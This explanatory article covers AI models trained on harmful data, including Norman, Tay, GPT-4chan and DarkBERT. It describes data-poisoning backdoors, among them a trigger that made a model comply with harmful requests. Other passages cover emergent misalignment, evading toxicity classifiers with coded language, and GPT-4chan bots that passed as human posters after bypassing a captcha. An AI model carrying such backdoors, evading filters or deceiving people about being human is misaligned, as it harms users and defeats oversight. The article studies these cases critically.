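# AI systems deliberately trained on or connected to harmful data

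## What a harmful data source is and how it reaches a model

An AI model learns from data, and its developer chooses most of that data. Developers usually try to keep out hateful, criminal, dangerous or false material, but some knowingly train a model on it or let the model read it while answering. A few do this to provoke people or spread an ideology, and others do it to study toxicity, detect crime or test a system's safety.

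An early and much publicised example is Norman, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that writes one-sentence captions for images. Yanardag, Cebrian and Rahwan (2018) launched it on April Fools' Day and describe it in *Norman* as an idea pushed "to the extreme" to make the public think about biased data. According to the project page, MIT Media Lab's *Norman*, the team trained the model on captions from a Reddit forum whose members document real deaths. They then showed inkblots to Norman and to a standard captioning model trained on MSCOCO, a widely used collection of captioned everyday photographs. BBC's *Are you scared yet?* printed some of the results. For one blot, the standard model described a group of birds on a tree branch, and Norman described a man being electrocuted. For another, the standard model described two people standing side by side, and Norman described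 a man jumping from a window.

Norman's makers used only the captions, which they matched with randomly generated inkblots, according to their own note, reproduced in AAU's *Meet Norman, the World's First Psychopath AI*. Digital Trends' *MIT trained an A.I. using morbid Reddit captions* also mentions only captions. The BBC reported that the team showed Norman pictures of people dying, but the makers are the better authority.

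If the pictures were random, nothing in the training data connected a particular shape with a particular description, so Norman could learn what sort of sentence to write but could hardly learn which shapes it fit. Discover's *'Psychopath AI' Offers A Cautionary Tale for Technologists* says that Norman has no urge to kill and "just can't see anything else".

The demonstration showed that one method yields very different output when given different captions. Iyad Rahwan, one of the makers, drew a stronger conclusion, telling the BBC that "data matters more than the algorithm." Norman cannot support that claim, because the team varied the data but kept the method the same, so they didn't measure how much the method matters. Norman also doesn't show what happens when gruesome captions make up one part in a thousand of an otherwise ordinary dataset, which is much closer to a real developer's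 situation.

### Four kinds of harmful material

A harmful data source is a body of material that is hateful, criminal, dangerous or systematically false, however it is used. For example, a hate forum is still a harmful source when a university trains a hate-speech detector on it.

Hateful language covers slurs, threats and contempt for a group of people. Criminal or illegal material includes records of crime, such as listings on a drug market, and files that are illegal to possess, especially child abuse images. Dangerous technical knowledge differs from the other categories because it may be accurate, courteous and lawfully published, like a paper on what makes a virus spread more easily. Falsehood covers conspiracy theories, quack cures and the denial of documented history.

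Real sources mix these kinds of harm. An antisemitic conspiracy site, for example, is both hateful and false. The distinctions still matter because a remedy for one kind often does nothing about another. A filter for abusive language will catch much hateful text but miss the virology paper, and a fact-checker won't flag a correct recipe for a nerve agent.

Norman's captions fit the definition only loosely, because a description of a death need not be hateful, criminal, dangerous or false. Training on nothing but such descriptions distorted the model.

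### Three routes into a model

A harmful data source can reach a language model through pretraining, finetuning or retrieval. An invented example is a forum thread whose members insist that the measles vaccine contains a tracking chip.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer gathers a very large corpus, and the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that such a corpus includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who publishes online may contribute to it. When training reaches the thread, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The thread is one document among a vast number, and the same corpus is likely to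 contain rebuttals of the chip story, news reports about it and medical pages on the vaccine. The result is a base model, meaning one that has been pretrained but not yet trained further. It can continue a chip theorist's post or a doctor's leaflet equally convincingly.

Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It forms part of post-training, which is everything a developer does after pretraining to shape how the model behaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from this later stage. To finetune on the thread, a developer would recast it as questions and answers: "Is the measles vaccine safe?", followed by the forum's reply. Training then lowers a quantity called the loss, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, write in a standard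 form:

loss = −(1/|y|) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the question, y is the wanted answer, |y| is the length of that answer in tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given the question and the answer so far. The loss is small when the model gives the wanted answer a high probability. Pretraining lowers much the same quantity without a question in front, but on different data. A finetuning set may hold only a few thousand examples, and in this case they all support the chip story, with no doctor's leaflet among them. The finetuned model will tend to state the chip story as fact to anyone who asks.

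Chen and colleagues note that finetuning on harmful data, and sometimes even harmless data, can erode safe behaviour a model learned earlier. Finetuning on insecure code or bad advice can also cause harmful behaviour well outside those subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system finds documents that match the user's question, appends them to the model's input and asks the model to answer based on them. If someone posts the thread at noon, a user who asks about the vaccine at one o'clock may receive an answer that draws on it, even though the model was never trained on it. The model might repeat the claim or cite it as a false rumour, depending on its training and on what else the search found. Once the forum deletes the thread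 and the search index drops it, it no longer influences answers to new questions. The influence of pretraining data is harder to remove, but a developer can inspect a training corpus in advance, which is impossible with posts that nobody has written yet.

The system prompt is a fourth influence on a model's answers, and people often mistake it for data. It is the operator's standing set of instructions, which the software places in the model's input before the user's message. Sadeddine and colleagues call it a "pre-prompt" and explain that it sets out what kinds of answer the operator expects and what the model should avoid. If the prompt tells the model to distrust health authorities and to give the view they suppress, the answers may closely resemble the forum thread, even if the thread played no part in training and no search has fetched it. A user cannot tell from the answers whether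 the prompt or the thread is responsible, but the operator can find out by editing the instruction and asking again with the same parameters and documents. When a chatbot's tone changes overnight, its instructions or its retrieved documents are likelier causes than pretraining, which takes far longer.

### Deliberate access, accident and poisoning

Access to a harmful source is deliberate when the developer knows what the source contains and chooses to train a model on it or connect a model to it. In the BBC's article on Norman, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson worried about one form of this, in which programmers choose to build badness or bias into machines. The term applies whatever the developer's motive, so it covers both a team that trains a crime detector on criminal forums and a propagandist who gives a chatbot harmful data.

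The same forum might enter a model by accident, because a web crawl collected it and nobody checked. An outsider might also plant material to change the model against its developer's wishes, which is called data poisoning. Poisoners can use any route into a model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by stage, including pretraining, finetuning and retrieval.

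Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known case of users corrupting a system. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day Tay was defending white supremacists and calling for genocide. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users, but did not explain how it worked. PCWorld reported that many people believed users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay had both repeated what they said and added it to its vocabulary.

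Tay could echo a user's words without learning anything from them. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay starting with echoes and ending with racially charged tweets of its own, which would suggest that users' messages had changed the system more lastingly. Lee's apology did not settle whether they had. It seems clear that Microsoft chose the channel but not the messages that came through it, which makes Tay a case of poisoning through an input that the developer had left open.

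Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that an outside attacker controls some percentage of the corpus, say 0.1%. Large models would then be hard to poison, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of AI) and the Alan Turing Institute.

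The researchers pretrained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They were trying to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does, so that the model would write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They compared the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how improbable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

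One hundred documents were not enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The older figure of 0.1% would have meant about 155,000 documents at the study's average document length. The same pattern held in finetuning. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

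Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen pages into the corpus. The trigger was also a special phrase, so the clean text contained little or nothing about it that could counteract the poison, whereas a corpus contains a great deal of other writing about immigrants that could counteract a hateful post about them. The study therefore gives no reason to think that 250 hateful posts would make a model hateful, but it does show that the percentage of bad text in a corpus can be a poor guide to its effect.

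### Legitimate roles for harmful data

A careful developer may still have good reason to use such material. A hate-speech detector, for example, needs examples of hate speech. It outputs a label or a score, so it can reproduce little of its training data.

Harmful material can also serve as an example of what to avoid. A developer finetunes the model on harmful requests (x in the formula above) paired with safe replies (y), and training makes only the replies more probable. Chen and colleagues use such pairs to keep a model's behaviour safe while it learns an unrelated task.

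Developers also use dangerous requests in testing, to check whether a model refuses them. Chen and colleagues keep their safety test prompts separate from the training pool so that a model cannot pass by memorising the answers.

In all these uses, the developer avoids giving the public a model that writes harmful text. GPT-4chan's developer, by contrast, trained the model on a hate forum and released it to the public.

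### Scoring toxicity

Toxicity means rude, hateful or threatening language, and researchers usually measure it with an automatic classifier that gives each text a score from 0 to 1. To build one, developers collect comments, ask people to label them and train a model to predict the labels. The best-known classifier is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help websites moderate their comments. According to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. An error in the classifier can therefore affect both what a model learns and how researchers grade its output.

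Classifiers make many errors. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran 10,000 samples of African-American English and 10,000 of standard American English through toxic-bert, another classifier. The mean toxicity score was 0.279 for the first set and 0.148 for the second. On the narrower label of "identity hate", the ratio was nearly nine to one. A gap between averages shows bias only to the extent that the two sets match in content, but differences in subject matter seem unlikely to explain such a large ratio.

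Merely mentioning a group can raise a text's toxicity score. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in August 2017 Perspective rated "I am a woman" twice as toxic as "I am a man", though the tool had improved a good deal by 2020. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective scores German as more toxic, and cites earlier work in which reordering a sentence's words, or changing it from active to passive, changed the score significantly. Scores can also be too low. The same paper describes how writers can substantially lower a message's score by swapping in well-known antisemitic codes.

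Quoted speech should cause similar trouble. A court report that repeats a threat contains the same words as the threat, and a classifier that responds mainly to words will score the two alike. A developer who then removes everything above some threshold will remove testimony and condemnation from the corpus along with the abuse.

*Why So Toxic?* (2022) compared Perspective's labels with the majority vote of three human judges and found a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.64. About half of the texts Perspective flagged were toxic in the judges' view, and it missed about a third of those they considered toxic. The researchers still thought it accurate enough for their purpose, which was to compare chatbots. Perspective also agreed with toxic-bert 96.1% of the time, but two classifiers can agree because they make the same mistakes.

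A toxicity score also doesn't measure whether text is dangerous or true. The virology paper and a politely worded post about the vaccine chip would both score close to zero.

Researchers will soon be unable to check Perspective's older results. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

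## GPT-4chan: a model trained on a hate forum and released to the public

GPT-4chan is a language model that imitates the "Politically Incorrect" board, or /pol/, of the web forum 4chan. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher known for YouTube videos that explain machine-learning papers, presented it in a video on 3 June 2022. He had already used bots running the model to write about 30,000 posts on /pol/ without telling the board's users. When he released the video, he also put the model online for anyone to download.

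Kilcher did three separate things, though people argued about them as one episode. He trained a model on hateful text, let it post to people who thought they were talking to other people, and published the weights (the parameters needed to run the model). Several critics who condemned the bots did not object to the training.

### The board and the dataset

The posts came from a public research dataset. 4chan deletes threads about a week after they go inactive, so anyone studying the board has to save them before then. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes software that checked the list of active threads every five minutes and saved each thread in full once it had closed. Between June 2016 and November 2019, it collected 134.5 million posts from nearly 3.4 million threads. It saved the text but not the pictures, which later made the bots recognizable.

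They then scored the posts with Perspective, a toxicity classifier, which rated 37% of them above 0.5 for toxicity and 27% above 0.5 for "severe toxicity", a label less sensitive to friendly swearing. /pol/ shows a flag beside each post, and users can pick a political flag instead of their country's. "Nazi" was the most common political flag, with 1.2 million posts. The researchers also grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and the top topics in every year included racist or antisemitic slurs.

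Nearly two thirds of /pol/ is not toxic by Perspective's scores. The scores probably understate the board's toxicity, because Perspective often misses coded antisemitism, and the researchers mention coded language as one thing the dataset is useful for studying.

The researchers who compiled the archive hoped others would use it to train hate-speech classifiers and to trace how stories spread from 4chan to the rest of the web. *4chan & 8chan embeddings* (Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw, 2020) had a similar aim. It turned more than 30 million posts from the /pol/ boards of 4chan and its offshoot 8chan into word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that record which words tend to appear near each other. The embeddings, which can't write posts, were also made freely available.

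### From GPT-J to the bots

Kilcher started from GPT-J, a freely available base model with 6 billion parameters. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) that GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had guardrails that would have stopped him. According to Kilcher's documentation page for the model, *GPT-4chan*, he finetuned GPT-J for one epoch, or a single pass through the dataset.

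Kilcher trained the model on millions of raw threads rather than a small set of questions and answers, so it learned to continue a thread as a /pol/ user would. He said in the video that it captured the board's "mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information whatsoever".

He then wrote bots to post the model's output in live threads. *AI Bot Let Loose on 4chan's /pol* (2022), a forum discussion of the video, says he bypassed the board's captcha and used proxy servers that made all the posts appear to come from the Seychelles. Vice reported that nine bots posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours and, by Kilcher's estimate, wrote more than 10% of all posts on /pol/ that day. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports ten bots and 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods. The two accounts are consistent if Kilcher ran the bots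 a second time, as the forum discussion also says he did. The 10% figure is plausible, since the board averaged about 112,000 posts a day in the research dataset.

Users soon noticed that something was wrong and opened threads to work out who was posting so much from the Seychelles. Some suspected a government agent and others a team. Some guessed that it was a bot, but others replied that it didn't respond like one. According to Mellor, its frequent blank posts exposed it. Real users of /pol/ often post a picture without any text. The dataset kept those posts but dropped the pictures, which left about 3 million posts with no text. The model learned from them to reply without text, but the bots couldn't attach pictures, and users correctly concluded that the posts were automated. They kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher had switched his off.

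The flag, the number of posts and the blank posts gave the bots away, so their wording seems to have passed as human. This is less impressive than it sounds, because posts on /pol/ are mostly short and its readers tolerate a lot of nonsense. Kilcher first planned to write a paper on the bots as a sort of Turing test, which tests whether people can tell a machine from a human. He dropped the plan at some point, according to Andrey Kurenkov, who read the project's public chat for an article in The Gradient (2022).

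### The TruthfulQA score

Kilcher also claimed that GPT-4chan was "more truthful, yes more truthful, than any other GPT out there", as quoted in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. His evidence was the model's score on a test that *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced.

The test has 817 questions on health, law, finance, politics and other subjects, and its makers chose questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One question might be what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The answer "you get arthritis" appears many times on the web, so a model trained on web text will tend to repeat it. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for humans. The largest models generally did worst, as one would expect if larger models learn the misconceptions better along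 with everything else.

In the multiple-choice version, which Kilcher emphasised, the model gets several possible answers, one of them true, and its choice is the one it gives the highest probability. GPT-4chan chose the true answer 22.5% of the time, and picking at random would give 22.6%. With 817 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so GPT-4chan's result is indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-J and GPT-3 had scored slightly lower. They did worse than chance because they tended to give popular errors a higher probability than the true answer.

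A model that scores below chance can improve just by becoming more random. Kurenkov argues in The Gradient that finetuning most likely made the model forget some of the misconceptions, so its choices drifted towards chance. He adds that finetuning GPT-J on random strings would have produced an even better score. He reports no experiment to prove this, but GPT-J's below-chance score supports his argument.

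GPT-4chan also did better than the others when it had to write its own answers, but this task gives a contrarian model real advantages. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a refusal passes, and so does a true but irrelevant remark. Each question is also based on a popular misconception, so a model that habitually contradicts popular beliefs will be right fairly often even without any relevant knowledge. It would contradict true beliefs too, but the test has few questions that would reveal this. The grading is also open to doubt, because a version of GPT-3 marked the written answers, and its training data probably included few that read like /pol/ posts.

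Outscoring GPT-3 on this benchmark was not a major achievement. Larger models tended to score worse on it, and GPT-3 was many times larger than GPT-J. GPT-3 had also been used to help filter the questions, which put it at a further disadvantage.

Kilcher later said he had meant to show that the benchmark was flawed. Kurenkov knew of no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way. This seems a little unfair, since Kilcher told Vice that his evaluation had "exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks", and *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) also describes the video as a critique of TruthfulQA. When Kilcher says in the video that finetuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably" makes a model more truthful, he seems to be joking about the test's flaws. But he repeated the claim seriously in the model's documentation, and Hugging Face, which hosted the model, later cited the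 score as a reason to keep it online.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) have since replaced the multiple-choice format. They explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that a model might do well on the old version by picking the answer that differs from the others. This flaw is separate from the one that made GPT-4chan, which never scored above chance, look better than it was.

### The objection to the bots

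Few people objected to the training. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, Cramer (posting as KCramer) wrote that she could understand building something from 4chan data and testing it. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, agreed that there was "nothing wrong" with that. Kilcher's documentation suggests one legitimate use. GPT-J and GPT-4chan each assign a probability to any piece of text, and text with a much higher probability under GPT-4chan than under GPT-J is likely to resemble /pol/. A moderator could use that difference to flag toxic comments without generating any. Kilcher calls the first experiments promising.

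Oakden-Rayner objected to what she considered an experiment on people. She said that Kilcher had exposed users of a public forum, many of them teenagers in her view, to machine-written abuse without their knowledge or consent, and that no research ethics board would have allowed it. Kilcher told Vice that he was not an academic and that this was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He said he had limited the number of posts and that nobody on 4chan was "even a bit hurt". He also argued that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language, and that his critics could not name a single instance of harm.

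That defence is mostly about harm and barely addresses consent. Researchers have to ask for consent beforehand because nobody yet knows whether harm will follow, so a lack of known victims afterwards can't make up for not asking. Although a YouTuber answers to no ethics board, the project had begun partly as research, and Kilcher logged the users' exchanges with his bots and offered the logs to AI researchers.

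Neither side had much evidence about harm. Cramer tried the public demo four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a racial slur and another was an antisemitic conspiracy theory about climate change. She judged three of the four replies to be "off the rails" and estimated that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic, but four trials are too few to support that estimate. Kilcher called his bots the mildest thing on the board, and he gave no measurement either. Perspective scored 37% of the posts in the dataset above 0.5. At the same rate, about 11,000 of the bots' posts would have scored above 0.5.

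Roman Ring, an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, argued that the bots had strengthened the board's echo chamber and might have pushed somebody over the edge. That is possible, but the board's human users wrote far more similar posts on those days, and it is hard to see how anyone could have detected the bots' effect.

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated an open letter titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". They accepted that there could be a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but condemned Kilcher for using the model to post deceptively, without identifying it as a bot. They acknowledged that AI researchers had no shared norms for releasing models, but said researchers must still speak up against a clearly irresponsible act. By 5 July 360 people had signed, including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua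 Bengio, and Papasavva and Zannettou, who had helped publish the dataset.

Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* argued that a letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". This objection has some merit, since hundreds of professors and company scientists opposed one man who, according to the letter itself, had broken no agreed rule of the field. But the rule against experimenting on people without their consent is much older than language models, and Kilcher didn't need a new norm to know of it. Strangers sent Oakden-Rayner, one of his critics, transphobic and hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

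### The objection to publishing the weights

Kilcher's bots ran for about two days, but published weights can circulate indefinitely. Oakden-Rayner wanted him to control access as medical researchers do with sensitive datasets, by requiring people to register, describe their project and sign a usage agreement. Kilcher challenged her to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" did not. He had withheld the bots' code, and he told Vice that the model was "very unsuitable for running targeted anything" because it was hard to get specific output from it.

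Arthur Holland Michel, a writer on AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, answered that the danger was the volume of posts. He asked what a coordinated team of a hundred could do, given that one person had posted 30,000 comments in a few days. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, thought the demand for proof of harm was misguided because people shouldn't have to wait for damage that anyone can foresee.

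The disagreement is over how much work the release saved a would-be abuser. The dataset, GPT-J and a guide to finetuning it were all public, so a competent programmer with enough computing power could have made the same model. Kurenkov replies in The Gradient that doing this is far from trivial for many people, and that Kilcher had done it for everyone. Kurenkov seems right about that, though the saving was modest, and the abuser would still have had to write the bots and get them past a website's defences.

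Kilcher's comparison of the model to a list of swear words is weaker. He had just shown that the model, unlike a word list, could take part in conversations for hours while users argued over whether it was human.

He could also easily have shared the weights only with researchers who contacted him, as he offered to do with the logs of the bots' conversations. Kurenkov mentions earlier projects in which researchers trained models to generate hate speech as a way to improve detectors, but none of those projects released such a model to the public.

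### Hugging Face's three decisions

Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing AI models, at first decided to leave GPT-4chan up. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, explained why in KCramer's discussion. He called the bots "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said he would have tried to talk Kilcher out of them. But he thought the model was useful for finding out what such training data does, and for studying parts of the web that already end up in the pretraining data of large models. He also cited the TruthfulQA result. The company required that Kilcher clearly warn readers about the model's problems and that the widget that lets visitors try a model in their browser stay off. Keeping the widget off did little good as long as Kilcher's own website offered a public demo.

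Delangue was already planning a "gate", a feature that makes users request access to a model. Commenters quickly objected that if the company had decided such models needed a gate, it made no sense to leave GPT-4chan open while engineers built one, especially after a thousand downloads. Hugging Face rushed out a first version of the gate on 7 June and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards it blocked downloads altogether.

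Kilcher deserves some credit because, according to Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, he contacted the company before he released the model. Tunstall said that the gate was not ready at the time and that "we probably should have asked him to delay". Delangue's complaint that Kilcher hadn't asked was about the bots.

The notice on the disabled page describes using the model for hate speech, harassment or spam, on websites that prohibit bots, as misuse. That explains why Hugging Face would turn away some users, but not all of them. One of the first people to complain in the discussion wanted the model for research, and another user promptly directed him to a copy elsewhere. Blocking every download therefore mostly hindered people who were willing to ask permission.

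### Copies and later models

People had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed it, according to The Gradient, and several of them offered copies elsewhere. One copy, *GPT-4chan Model* (2022), lists Kilcher as the creator, but another user uploaded it to the Internet Archive in the early hours of 7 June, about when Hugging Face restricted access to the model. The disabled page was still on Kilcher's Hugging Face profile in 2025. On it, he disclaims any connection with the copies but gives the files' hashes, which downloaders can use to check that a copy is genuine. One developer averaged GPT-4chan in equal parts with another model, Pygmalion-6b, to make *ChanMalion*, and published the result on Hugging Face.

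A determined user no longer needs the original GPT-4chan. In early 2025 a developer called v2ray announced two new models, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, finetuned from open models by Meta and Mistral. According to *GPT4chan Series Release*, they were trained mostly on 4chan posts from 2023, excluding /pol/, the board used to train the original. v2ray cites curiosity and fun as the reasons for making them, whereas the makers of later ideological chatbots wanted to spread their beliefs. In a disclaimer, v2ray asks users to use the models only for research and to moderate the output before posting it, but anyone can download the smaller model under a permissive licence, according to *GPT4chan-8B*.

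The closest successor is frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, online in 2026. Its developers trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on more than 2 million threads from a cleaned version of the same /pol/ dataset. They give the weights only to verified researchers and forbid showing the output to people who haven't agreed to see it. Both rules address complaints that critics made in 2022, although the model's page also links to a website where visitors can try it.

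They published scores from before and after the training, and this time the TruthfulQA score fell, from 56.3 to 48.5 on a variant of the multiple-choice test. frzr-labs attributed this to conspiracy theories and satire in the data. That may be part of the cause, but accuracy fell on 11 of the 13 tests that measure it, and the largest loss, 8.5 points, was in mathematics, where conspiracy theories are an unlikely cause. A general loss of ability would explain both drops. The developers suspect that many threads confused the model because they make no sense without their pictures. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that 4chan makes models truthful. GPT-J already scored low on TruthfulQA in 2022, so its score had much less room to fall than Qwen's.

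Some developers still say that training on 4chan data improves models. The page for *Assistant Pepe 70B*, updated in April 2026, reports a score of 35.25 on one measure of intelligence, compared with 31.37 for a Llama model, and presents this as evidence that 4chan data is valuable. This comparison can't separate the effect of the 4chan posts from the effects of everything else that changed in finetuning. A fair test would train the same model twice, with and without the posts. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison in pretraining, for a different purpose.

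*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports a more careful experiment. The researchers had a language model rewrite a sample of /pol/ conversations to remove the toxicity and keep the facts. They finetuned a small model, Flash 8B, on the cleaned text and quizzed it on facts from the posts. It answered 92% correctly, more than before the finetuning. The quiz tested only whether the information survived the cleaning, so the score doesn't show that the posts were accurate. The finetuned model also sounded more human. Gemini Pro 1.5, used as a detector, failed to recognise 31% of its replies as machine-written, compared with 4% before. Kilcher's bots owed much of their success to sounding like people, and this result suggests that a model can learn some of that style from /pol/ even after the abuse is removed.

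## DarkBERT: training on dark web text to find crime

DarkBERT is a language model that helps investigators find criminal activity on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with software such as Tor, which hides the addresses of visitors and websites. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, and S2W, a company that monitors the dark web, trained it on drug listings, hacking pages, pornography and other text from that network (Jin, Jang et al., 2023). The material is at least as bad as the posts on /pol/, but DarkBERT can do much less with it than GPT-4chan could, because it can't write posts or hold a conversation.

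### A model that fills in blanks

GPT-4chan learned to predict each token from the tokens before it. DarkBERT learned by masked language modelling, in which the training software hides some of the tokens in a text and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Training lowers a loss much like the one for finetuning:

loss = −(1/|M|) Σ log p(x_i | the text with the tokens in M hidden)

M is the set of hidden positions, |M| is their number, and x_i is the token that originally stood at position i.

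A model trained this way also turns any text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so S2W's *AI Language Model Specialized in Darkweb (DarkBERT)* (2023) calls it an encoder. To build a detector, researchers add a small classifier that maps those numbers to a label, such as "drugs" or "ransomware leak site".

Some people who obtained the model had expected a chatbot. In *Can I Chat With DarkBERT*, Joelprakash04 asked for help because chatting with it didn't work. In *darkBERT*, hamirii wondered whether it could give detailed responses, and another user explained that it predicts the missing word in a sentence.

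This limits the harm DarkBERT can do. A phishing email is a long, coherent text, and DarkBERT only fills in missing words in existing text. A user could probably produce sentences by filling gaps repeatedly, but freely available text generators do this far better. The remaining risks are that the model reveals personal data from its training corpus, or that criminals use it to find the same things investigators look for.

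### Building the corpus

The team started from public lists of Tor addresses and followed links from page to page. Their crawler saved only text, to avoid collecting illegal images. They kept only the pages in English, about 6.1 million.

Many of these pages were useless for training. Very short pages were mostly error messages and login screens, and very long ones were mostly lists of keywords or repeated strings. The team removed pages with fewer than 500 or more than 10,000 characters, which left 5.4 million pages.

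The researchers then sorted the pages into nine categories with an automatic classifier. Pornography made up 41.7% of the pages, while gambling and weapons made up less than 1% each. A model trained on this mixture would have learned mainly the language of pornography, so they deleted pages at random from the largest categories. They also removed duplicates, which are very common on the dark web.

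The final corpus had 1.7 million pages and 5.83 gigabytes of text. S2W's *Beyond General LLMs* (2025) gives the figure as about six million pages, but that is roughly the size of the original crawl.

Hacking pages made up only 4% of the final corpus, compared with 17% for pornography, even though the researchers wanted the model mainly for cybersecurity. This happened because the team balanced the categories before removing duplicates, and about three quarters of the hacking text left after balancing was duplicated. Removing duplicates first would probably have kept more hacking text in the corpus.

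The last step hid identifying details. The software replaced email, web, IP and cryptocurrency addresses with placeholders, so the model would learn that an address appeared there but not which one. It did the same with any unbroken string of 38 or more characters, since most were file hashes or noise. This reduced the corpus to 5.20 gigabytes.

The team started with RoBERTa, a general encoder that Facebook developed in 2019, and continued its training on the dark web text for about 15 days. This kept RoBERTa's knowledge of ordinary English and took much less computing than training a model from scratch. They trained one version on the raw text and another on the masked text, with the same settings, to see how much the masking hurt performance.

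### How much the dark web text helped

Jin and colleagues compared DarkBERT with RoBERTa and with BERT, an older general encoder from Google. They finetuned each model on part of a labelled dataset and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts so that every page was tested once. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct items that the model finds) as 2PR/(P + R). All scores are for masked text, and the BERT scores are from the better of two versions.

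| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | DarkBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pages, CoDA dataset | 92.8 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Classifying pages, DUTA dataset | 78.2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Detecting ransomware leak sites | 70.8 | 44.3 | 84.1 |
| Spotting noteworthy forum threads | 28.8 | 18.7 | 54.2 |

In the page classification test, the models sorted pages by type of activity. The test used CoDA, which has 8,855 pages in ten categories, and 6,524 pages from DUTA in thirteen categories. DarkBERT scored only about one point higher than RoBERTa. The pages that only DarkBERT classified correctly tended to contain jargon, such as the name of a service selling stolen credit cards, to which the general models gave little weight. But most drug or gambling pages use words anyone would recognise, and a general model can learn to sort them from a few thousand examples.

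The gain was much larger for leak sites, where ransomware gangs publish the files of victims who refuse to pay. DarkBERT scored 13 points above BERT on this test. The researchers followed the sites of 54 gangs for two years and took up to three pages from each, 105 in total. They added 679 other pages on similar subjects, such as hacking and finance, to make the test harder.

RoBERTa's very low score is suspicious, because DarkBERT is RoBERTa with extra training, and RoBERTa did slightly better than BERT at classifying pages. With so few examples, finetuning may have failed in some runs, so BERT seems the fairer comparison for DarkBERT.

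The leak site test was also easier than real monitoring. The researchers don't say whether they kept all of each gang's pages in either the training data or the test data. If they didn't, a model could recognise a site's layout or slogans from a page it had already trained on, which wouldn't help it detect a new gang's site. Leak sites are far rarer on the dark web than in the test. DarkBERT's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the pages that weren't from leak sites. At that rate, a crawl of 100,000 similar pages would produce over 2,000 false alarms.

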